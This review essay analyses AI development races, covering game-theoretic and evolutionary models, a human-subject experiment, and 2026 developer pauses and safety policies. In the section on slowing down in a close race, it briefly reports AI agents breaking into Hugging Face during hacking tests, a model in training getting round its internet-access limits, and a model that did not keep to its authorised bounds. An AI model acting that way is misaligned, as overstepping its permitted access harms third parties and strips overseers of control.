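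Dividing the prize, much as a windfall clause does, would remove the incentive to deploy too early. In this example, if the loser were guaranteed about 44 percent of the prize, the developers would have so little to fear from losing that neither would deploy until it was worthwhile for the two of them together.

The developers are equally safe and equally ready, so the model has no capability gap Δ and cannot show how a leader would behave if its rival were two years from being able to deploy. Tan discusses the gap only informally, suggesting that the leader could wait if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time. A laggard that saw the leader about to finish, however, might rush out an unsafe system.

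The model's formula for safety suggests that waiting could greatly reduce the risk. It sets π at 1 − exp(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research succeeds. If λ is 0.5 per year, two years of research leave a 37 percent risk and four years leave 14 percent. A leader that has done two years of research and knows its rival needs two more years could therefore wait and cut the risk by more than half without any danger of losing. Much of the pessimism in the model's results comes from the assumption that the rival is ready now.

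The disaster term also stops cancelling out if the developers differ in safety. Tan considers a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance that its own system is safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, a D of 20 adds 2 to the value of going first, so the developers most afraid of disaster may be in the greatest hurry. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to let it win.

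### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

The opening example of two developers and a shortcut was a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer did better by racing whatever its rival did, although both would have been better off if both had been careful. In a trust problem, or stag hunt, racing is better only if the rival races, so two states that trust each other can hold back without outside enforcement.

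*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let a state dominate all others, that national security depends on who gets that power, and that a rival is racing or will race. Supporters add that racing would bring the great benefits of AGI sooner, and that researchers may need more advanced systems to learn how to make AI safe. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become overwhelming.

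This is a serious argument. If its assumptions are right, a state that holds back while its rival wins may never get a second chance, and no court could enforce the rival's promise to hold back too. The same danger appears in every version of the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to answer it:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
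|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing adds more risk than supporters admit** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **The winner may not be able to dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation has further benefits** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The added risk makes a race worse for both states but leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Doubt about whether winning would bring dominance removes the advantage of racing against a rival that holds back. The benefits of cooperation then give each state a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Without those benefits, neither state has a positive reason to hold back.

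Even in the last row, holding back is the wrong choice if the rival races. With those numbers, it makes sense only if the rival is at least one-third likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only an order of preference. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic when racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They would use verification, penalties and perhaps deterrence to influence the rival's choice.

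Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that the race is a trust dilemma because it threatens every state with war between great powers and a loss of control over AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose model Tan summarises, start from a prisoner's dilemma between equal states and find that it becomes a coordination problem once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan reconciles this with his own result by noting that the states in their model choose before a race begins, when restraint by both can still prevent the disaster, while the developers in his model assume that the rival will deploy anyway.

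Two unequal states can face different problems in the same race, though most of this debate treats the rivals as equals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this happens when C is 2 and the lead is 0.1, with W and σ as before. The leader's problem is trust, since it would pause if it could trust the laggard to pause. The laggard faces a prisoner's dilemma, since it would race whatever the leader did, even though it would prefer both to pause than both to race. Reassuring the laggard about the leader's intentions would therefore not be enough to make it pause.

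The gap also affects how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance may require being far ahead, not just first, and that rivals can narrow a lead by stealing a model or sabotaging the leader's work. A narrow win would then be worth much less than a wide one, but Roussel and colleagues keep W the same at every gap. If W is 0.3 for the nearly equal pair, it becomes stable for both states to pause even when C is zero, though it also remains stable for both to race until C reaches about 1.7. But if AI research accelerates itself, even a lead of a few months could grow into dominance, and close rivals would again have much to gain from winning.

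## Simulated populations and experiments with people

Simulations of AI races, in which players copy strategies that have worked, barely cover an initial gap between rivals. The only experiment on safety with human participants measures the gap, but its evidence that participants who are behind take less care is weaker than its title suggests.

### A race in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with high payoffs spread through a population. Pairs of players race through a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a player develops either safely or unsafely. A safe player advances one step and loses 1 unit of payoff. An unsafe player loses nothing and advances f steps, where f is more than 1 (1.5 in the main example).

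Players also earn income along the way. Each round brings in 4 units, which the two players split in proportion to their speed. After the cost of safety, a player's payoff for the round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who finishes first also wins a large prize, and players who tie share it. But an unsafe player may have a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is p for a player that is never safe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time. An unsafe player may also be caught in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

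The simulated population has 100 players. Some are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means that they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and may switch to that player's strategy. The chance that it switches is

1 / (1 + exp(−wd))

where d is how much more the other player earns and w is how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With w at 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time, in the long run, the population spends on each strategy.

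### Short races and long ones

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Suppose the race has 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. Two safe players each get half the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe players finish in about 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round if nothing goes wrong. A player that is unsafe against a safe rival gets 150 per round, and the rival gets none of the prize.

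With the risk of a setback included, two unsafe players expect 75(1 − p) each. They would be better off if both were safe when p is above one-third, or in general when

p > 1 − 1/f

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread. If half the population is safe and half is unsafe, a safe player averages 25 per round and an unsafe one averages 112.5(1 − p). Safety therefore pays better only when p is above about 0.78, or in general when

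p > 1 − 1/(3f)

For f = 1.5, this gives three regions:

| Chance of a setback (p) | Better for the players as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| **33% to 78%** | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| **Above 78%** | Safe development | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call the middle region the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only there. The zone grows when more than two players compete in each race, because at least one unsafe player is then more likely to win.

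When the risk is below a third, recklessness is better for everyone because the model's payoffs are per round, so winning the same prize sooner is a gain in itself. In the founding model, speed is valuable only for beating a rival.

In a race of a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and income drives the players' choices. If nobody checks for unsafe conduct, two unsafe players expect 2(1 − p) per round and two safe players get 1, so safety is better only when p is above 50 percent. If unsafe conduct has a 50 percent chance of being detected in each round, that threshold falls to 33 percent, but safety spreads even below it. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in long races, for example by monitoring less.

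That advice is based on welfare, which Han and colleagues measure by the players' average payoff. A setback can take away no more than players have earned. If rivals share the setback, the thresholds for short races do not change, but in long races unsafe development becomes more attractive to each player. The payoffs leave out people outside the race, so the advice does not apply to a technology that could kill them.

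The preprint's payoff table also favors conditionally safe players. Against an unsafe rival, such a player is unsafe in every round after the first but bears no risk of a setback. As a result, in a long race without monitoring, conditional safety spreads against unsafe development once p is above 25 percent, even though the players would earn more by being unsafe when p is below 50 percent. If the conditional player bore the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when p is above 50 percent, where it also earns the players more.

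### Unequal connections instead of unequal capabilities

All the players in this model start at the same point and are equally capable. A player can get ahead only by being unsafe. When an unsafe player finishes the 100-step race, a safe rival is about 33 steps behind. None of the three strategies depends on whether a player is ahead or behind.

Han and colleagues do not study head starts, but the effect of one can be calculated from the same rules. An unsafe player needs about 67 rounds to finish, so a safe rival that starts more than 33 steps ahead will beat it. With a smaller head start, the safe player loses the prize unless it also plays unsafely for part of the race. The same logic applies in the opening example of two developers and a shortcut.

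Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, make the players unequal in their connections rather than in capability. They place up to about a thousand players on a network, where each races only against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races, and sometimes copies a neighbour's strategy. To keep the simulations simple, they leave out the conditional strategy.

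On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly differ from those in a population where anyone can meet anyone. In short races, networks with a few highly connected players, or hubs, have less unsafe development than either at almost every combination of speed and risk, although the dilemma zone does not vanish. In long races, hubs tend to favour unsafe development, occasionally even when the players would earn more by being safe.

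Hubs take part in more races, so their total payoffs can be much larger, and neighbours copy players with large payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results are roughly the same as on the grid. The benefit therefore seems to depend on hubs' larger total payoffs, not on the shape of the network alone.

They also make some players permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, fixing the hubs as safe moves much of the population towards safety. If there are too few permanently safe players, giving them extra funding or speed does not make up for it. In a long race, making only the largest hub permanently safe is usually enough to convert everyone, even when players would have earned more by being unsafe.

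A hub resembles a company that competes in many markets, not one that is ahead in a race. Hubs start level with their rivals in every race and move at the same speeds, so these results concern influence rather than the capability gap Δ. The results would apply to a leader only if other developers copied it.

### An experiment with pairs of people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran this kind of race as an experiment for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each person played a company in a single race against another participant. The payoffs per round were those in the first table above. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

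The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Both players could see each other's choices and positions throughout, so this was a race with public information.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all their earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback did not harm the other.

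Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles each participant picked. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

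The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after behaviour in the other two groups did not match their model. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant. The comparison is complicated because the new group played months later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. Two players in the 10 percent group could also expect slightly more if both were always unsafe (61 units each) than if both were always safe (59), so it is not surprising that many chose unsafe development.

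Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing that their main predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns are coincidences.

The clearest pattern is that people followed their rivals. In a simple version of the regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later, though the evidence is marginal once the regression includes the other variables. In the preregistered regression, which differs slightly in that it allows for lasting differences between pairs, the association with the rival's last choice falls just short of significance (p = 0.057).

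### Did falling behind make people less careful?

The researchers measured race position as each player's lead in steps at the end of the previous round. A negative coefficient means that players were less likely to choose unsafe development the further ahead they were. The coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the regression includes the player's first-round choice and −0.238 (p = 0.113) if it does not, so it is significant at the 5% level only when that choice is included.

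Both figures apply only if the two players had just chosen safe development. In other situations, the effect of a lead is the sum of several coefficients. After a player's own unsafe choice, for example, an interaction of +0.466 has to be added to −0.296, which reverses the sign. Adding up the published coefficients gives:

| What happened in the previous round | Effect of one step of lead, with first-round choice | Effect of one step of lead, without it |
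|---|---|---|
| **Both players were safe** | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| **Only the rival was unsafe** | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| **Only the player was unsafe** | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| **Both players were unsafe** | +0.205 | +0.249 |

Suppose a player who is level with their opponent has a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development. If both players chose safe development in the previous round, the chance falls to 43 percent for a player one step ahead and rises to 57 percent for a player one step behind. If both chose unsafe development, it rises to 55 percent for the player ahead and falls to 45 percent for the player behind. The researchers do not report margins of error for the combined effects, so this reversal may be partly noise. Still, the estimates provide no evidence that players who were behind were less careful than those ahead after an unsafe round.

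Participants chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time, so both players were probably safe in only a minority of rounds. A version of the regression that averages over all four situations gives a coefficient of +0.106, which would mean that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. This coefficient also falls just short of significance, and including the first-round choice reduces it to +0.065.

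That doesn't show that a lead makes people careless either. Players could get ahead only by being unsafe more often than their rivals, so those with a lasting habit of unsafe play would tend to lead. This habit could hide a tendency for players who are behind to take risks. The first-round choice partly reflects the habit, which may be why the coefficient is more negative when the regression includes that choice. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the effects of earlier choices as causal. Measuring the effect of a lead by itself would require giving randomly chosen players a head start.

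The word "drives" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The researchers also plotted how often people made unsafe choices at each position, and they describe those who were behind as more inclined to make them. But the regressions support only the narrower claim that, after a round in which both players were safe, those who were behind may have been more likely to switch to unsafe development. That would fit the founding model's prediction that a larger visible lead makes a leader more careful. The evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe behaviour is stronger.

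### A risk that only winners face

The rules gave players who had fallen behind a reason other than fear to be unsafe. An unsafe choice earned a player 1.4 more units in that round, whatever the rival did. A player who was bound to lose risked nothing by taking the extra units, because losers faced no setback.

For a player who was bound to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each unsafe choice added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. That was an expected loss of over 10 units for a gain of 1.4. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the expected loss was only about 1.2 units. In the two high-risk groups, players with secure leads therefore had good reason to be much more careful than players who had no chance of winning. Position may have had only a faint effect because few leads were secure in such a short race, or because participants did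 not make this calculation.

The loser could even do better than the winner. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds, and a player who is always unsafe meets one who starts safe and then copies its opponent. The unsafe player wins by half a step but has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping its 118.4 units, so its expected payoff is about 11.8. The loser keeps 16.6 units for certain, so a player could avoid the danger by deliberately staying behind.

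In the founding model, a disaster harms every rival, so finishing second does not protect a developer as it can in the experiment. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people take more care when their own recklessness could ruin everyone, or whether someone who is behind would try harder to overtake a careless leader who endangered them both. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures would also harm other people.

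The researchers also built an evolutionary version of the experiment, adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When payoffs strongly influence imitation, unsafe choices almost disappear from the simulation at a maximum risk of 90 percent, but participants still made them more than half the time. To match the data, the researchers had to lower w to 0.01, so that a player copies someone who earns 10 more only 52.5 percent of the time. The simulation then reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but payoffs hardly affect behaviour in it, so the match is weak evidence that people chose for the reasons in the model.

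### Earlier races and tournaments

Earlier experiments on patent races also gave mixed results on how the gap affects investment. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002), by David Zizzo, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Tied players did invest more as they approached the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race progressed.

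In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of a lead, because they gave some players a head start and later switched the roles. Players needed 16 points to win and could buy 0, 1 or 2 points per round. If both invested in a round, each received an extra point. In theory, a player two or more points behind should stop investing, and the leader should then buy 1 point per round. Tied players should each buy 2.

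Tied players bought about 1.7 points per round on average, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. Leaders did ease off compared with tied players, though by less than the theory predicts. Followers kept spending, even though players who started in front won about 95 percent of the time. (The average for followers includes rounds in which they were only one point behind, when the theory allows for some investment.)

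Each person in Kassab and Xie's study took part in ten races, and followers spent less in the later ones. Their average effort fell from 1.10 points per round in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second among those who began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 among those who began with short races. People may learn to give up when they are behind. Participants in the AI experiment raced only once, so they had no chance to learn this. Giving up also saves money in a patent race, whereas a laggard in the AI experiment saved nothing by being safe.

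Other experiments that Kassab and Xie summarise suggest that a gap also affects cooperation. Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Their greater initial cooperation fits the models in which a small gap makes joint restraint easier, but its later breakdown is a bad sign for agreements that have to last until the end of a race. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less.

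In tournament experiments, people choose how much risk to take, which is closer to a choice about safety. Fernández Domingos and Han review this work and find that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. But the results vary with the contest's rules, people's relative standing and whether they have won or lost before.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives less support to the idea that laggards gamble. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* uses a natural experiment in which professional teams with unequal starting conditions competed over two stages. The results did not support theoretical predictions that teams in front might try harder or sabotage their rivals, or that teams behind might gamble at the end because they have nothing to lose.

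Taking risks in a tournament also differs somewhat from cutting safety in an AI race. A gamble usually helps a laggard by making its result less predictable, which gives it some chance of doing unusually well. Unsafe development makes a developer faster on average, which helps a leader too. So even if laggards reliably gambled in tournaments, leaders in an AI race might still have reason to cut safety.

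Role-playing exercises can include much more of the real situation, such as governments, company strategy and new technology, but it is harder to tell what causes their results. In the AI strategy game Intelligence Rising, most moves are policies that the players invent, and facilitators decide what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, 2024) draws on the experience of three facilitators who also helped create the game, and acknowledges that facilitators steer the story. If a lagging developer's gamble succeeds in such a game, the outcome partly reflects a facilitator's judgment.

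## How AI developers and states have behaved

Testing whether a lead makes the leader safer in practice requires measurements of the lead (Δ) and of changes in the leader's safety effort, plus some reason to link the two. For AI developers, there are rough measurements of the lead but hardly any of safety effort, because companies announce pauses and precautions without showing how much risk they remove. The reasons for linking the two usually come from the companies themselves, which care how their decisions look.

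### How far ahead the leader is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index for AI models. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position longest, for about a year from March 2023, followed by OpenAI's o1 at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

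How long a model stays at the top doesn't show how large Δ is. A model can lead narrowly for months, or lead widely for only a week before a rival releases a model it had already built. The seven-week figure is also for individual models, so a company may stay in front for longer if it overtakes its own model.

A more basic problem is that test scores, unlike Δ, include whatever a developer gained by cutting safety. If the laggard cuts safety more than the leader does, the index understates the lead.

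Fudenberg and Koh note that companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches). If he is right, a ranking of released models would have shown that lead late or not at all.

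Amodei estimated more broadly, in an essay of 30 November 2026, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei knows more about this than most people, but he was also arguing that his own company's delay was a large sacrifice.

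*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) independently estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at three months.

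Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use this figure as a stand-in for the gap between the United States and China. It is a rough measure of that gap because Chinese companies may have better models that they keep private, and some open models come from other countries. The index also compares only finished models, not the chips and electricity available for building the next ones, which a government would also need to consider to judge how far ahead it was.

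### Rules that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have published safety rules that mention their rivals. Anthropic's rules refer to a lead explicitly.

In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moved, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

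An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will** | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument** | To match or exceed the competitors' precautions | Yes, until it does |
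| **A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. In version 3.0 it meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The first row is close to the founding model with public information, in which a leader that knows it is ahead uses its lead to work on safety. Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant. The promise also requires clear evidence of the lead, so it does not bind the company if it is unsure how advanced its rivals are. If leads are as short as Epoch's figures suggest, the first row may seldom apply.

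The second row depends on how rivals behave, regardless of the capability gap, and resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries the modellers.

Rules like these can affect what a company is willing to admit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause. The new policy could cause a similar problem, because a company that has to wait only while its lead is significant has a reason to believe that its lead is small.

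Anthropic issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, keeps the clause about a significant lead and adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay in the cases the appendix specifies and remains free to delay in others.

OpenAI's rule depends on a rival's safeguards and does not mention a capability lead. In the April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of danger, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more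 protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Like the founding model, the clause allows for a careless laggard to make the leader less careful. But its conditions are stricter than anything in the model, and a company that followed them would stay more careful than the rival it was responding to. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

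### Slowing down in a close race

The founding model predicts that a leader with a rival close behind will take little care over safety, but two of the leading AI companies slowed down several times in 2026.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. That stop lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

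OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI describes its approach as pacing and accepts that its safety requirements slow down releases.

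In August 2026, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies.

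On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, nearly as long as a typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. More than 100 technical staff moved from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

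These pauses are hard to reconcile with that prediction. They are easier to explain if enmity is low, or if luck matters enough that a few weeks rarely decide the race. They are also consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which each company expects the other to hold back.

There are some signs of such an understanding. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, but its November delay had no such condition. OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Two months later, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin this work. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed on the day of Amodei's second essay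 that developers should prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The article adds that OpenAI considers its September pause to have hurt its competitive position.

Neither company made its pauses depend on the other's, and neither stopped releasing products. Anthropic released a new Claude Opus model ten days after the September essay, and new versions of two other models in November. Six leading AI and chip companies did sign one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which provides for safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it has no penalties and does not limit speed. In Gan's scenario, even a rule requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, would only cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to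 53.6 percent.

The Mythos episode is the best evidence from 2026 that a leader trades some of its lead for safety. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was several months ahead and gave up much of that lead by waiting four months. The later delay, when he described the race as close, was only six weeks.

However, the two delays held up different things. Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos while selected partners were using it to find and fix security flaws in their software. Delaying a release doesn't have to stop a company from using the model to build the next one, but the later delay affected the next model directly.

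None of this evidence measures the safety level (s). The pauses are reported in days and the staff moves in numbers of people. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. That is a substantial use of resources for safety, but it doesn't show how much safety OpenAI gained.

### Other reasons to slow down

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than the size of any lead does. The September pause directly followed a failure, and the company said what had gone wrong. Unlike the teams in most race models, a real developer can discover that its safeguards are worse than it thought, and its rivals can learn from the same accident. They might then all become more careful at once, even if the capability gap Δ stayed the same.

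Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. He says the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second reason is partly competitive, because a rival that stole the weights would wipe out Anthropic's lead. A delay spent on security may therefore protect the capability gap, Δ, as well as the public. This precaution could serve both safety and performance, which race models usually treat as alternatives.

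A fixed rule can also make it look as if a lead causes caution. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. The rule would have applied however far behind OpenAI's rivals were. But the leading company will usually be the first to build a dangerous model, and so the first to need such safeguards. Leaders would then look more careful than laggards even if no company considered its lead. The Mythos delay is ambiguous in the same way, because the model's ability to find security flaws was itself a reason for caution.

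The law may also matter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said that some of them went further than the law required. Legal duties of this kind do not depend on who is ahead. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers could also face lawsuits, which are a more immediate threat to it than its share of the harm from a possible catastrophe. There is no direct evidence that legal duties or the threat of lawsuits caused a pause.

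Reputation is harder to rule out, especially for Anthropic. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. After the shares began trading, the same delay appeared as an example of leadership on safety.

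The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. A major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The blog mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. That is a fair criticism of the six-week measurement, but a less persuasive reason to think Anthropic invented the delay. The blog itself accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic also first reported the delay as a cost, which is odd if it wanted only good publicity.

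### Races between states

Historical races have one advantage over the events of 2026, which is that people now know how they ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues use five of them to illustrate their model. They sort four by whether the rivals could see each other's capabilities and whether the gap was small or large, and say how much risk the laggard took in each:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
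| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The fifth case, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, illustrates rising decisiveness. Most of these cases are about how fast a state armed, and several look different when their dates are included.

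In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles quickly. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the rapid American buildup as a state taking risks because it thought it was behind.

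By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so it had added nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. The boast also did not start the programme, which President Eisenhower had made a top priority in 1955. Building more of an existing missile is also a different kind of race from inventing a dangerous technology, as the article itself points out.

**The space race.** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower then gave the US Vanguard project new urgency. Its first attempt to launch a satellite blew up on the launch pad in December, which gives the model some support. The United States launched its first satellite within four months of Sputnik.

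But the first American satellite went up on a version of an Army rocket that had been flying since 1956, not on a Vanguard, so the United States caught up partly by using technology it had already tested. Also, a rocket that explodes on the pad harms only its owner, so it is not a disaster in the model's sense.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case in which most states without nuclear weapons knew they were far behind and accepted civilian nuclear technology instead of racing. They mention Argentina and Brazil as states that could have built a bomb but chose not to run the risk.

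Argentina and Brazil each built uranium enrichment facilities outside international inspection during the 1970s and 1980s, and neither joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s. They changed course after their military governments had gone and relations between them had improved. The gap between them and the nuclear powers was large throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Falling enmity is a better explanation, which the model also allows.

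All six of South Africa's nuclear weapons were simple fission devices that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. The article wrongly describes the first, assembled in 1979, as thermonuclear, which would make it a hydrogen bomb. The error matters for the size of the gap, because a state with a hydrogen bomb might count as close to the leading powers, while one with a basic fission bomb was decades behind them.

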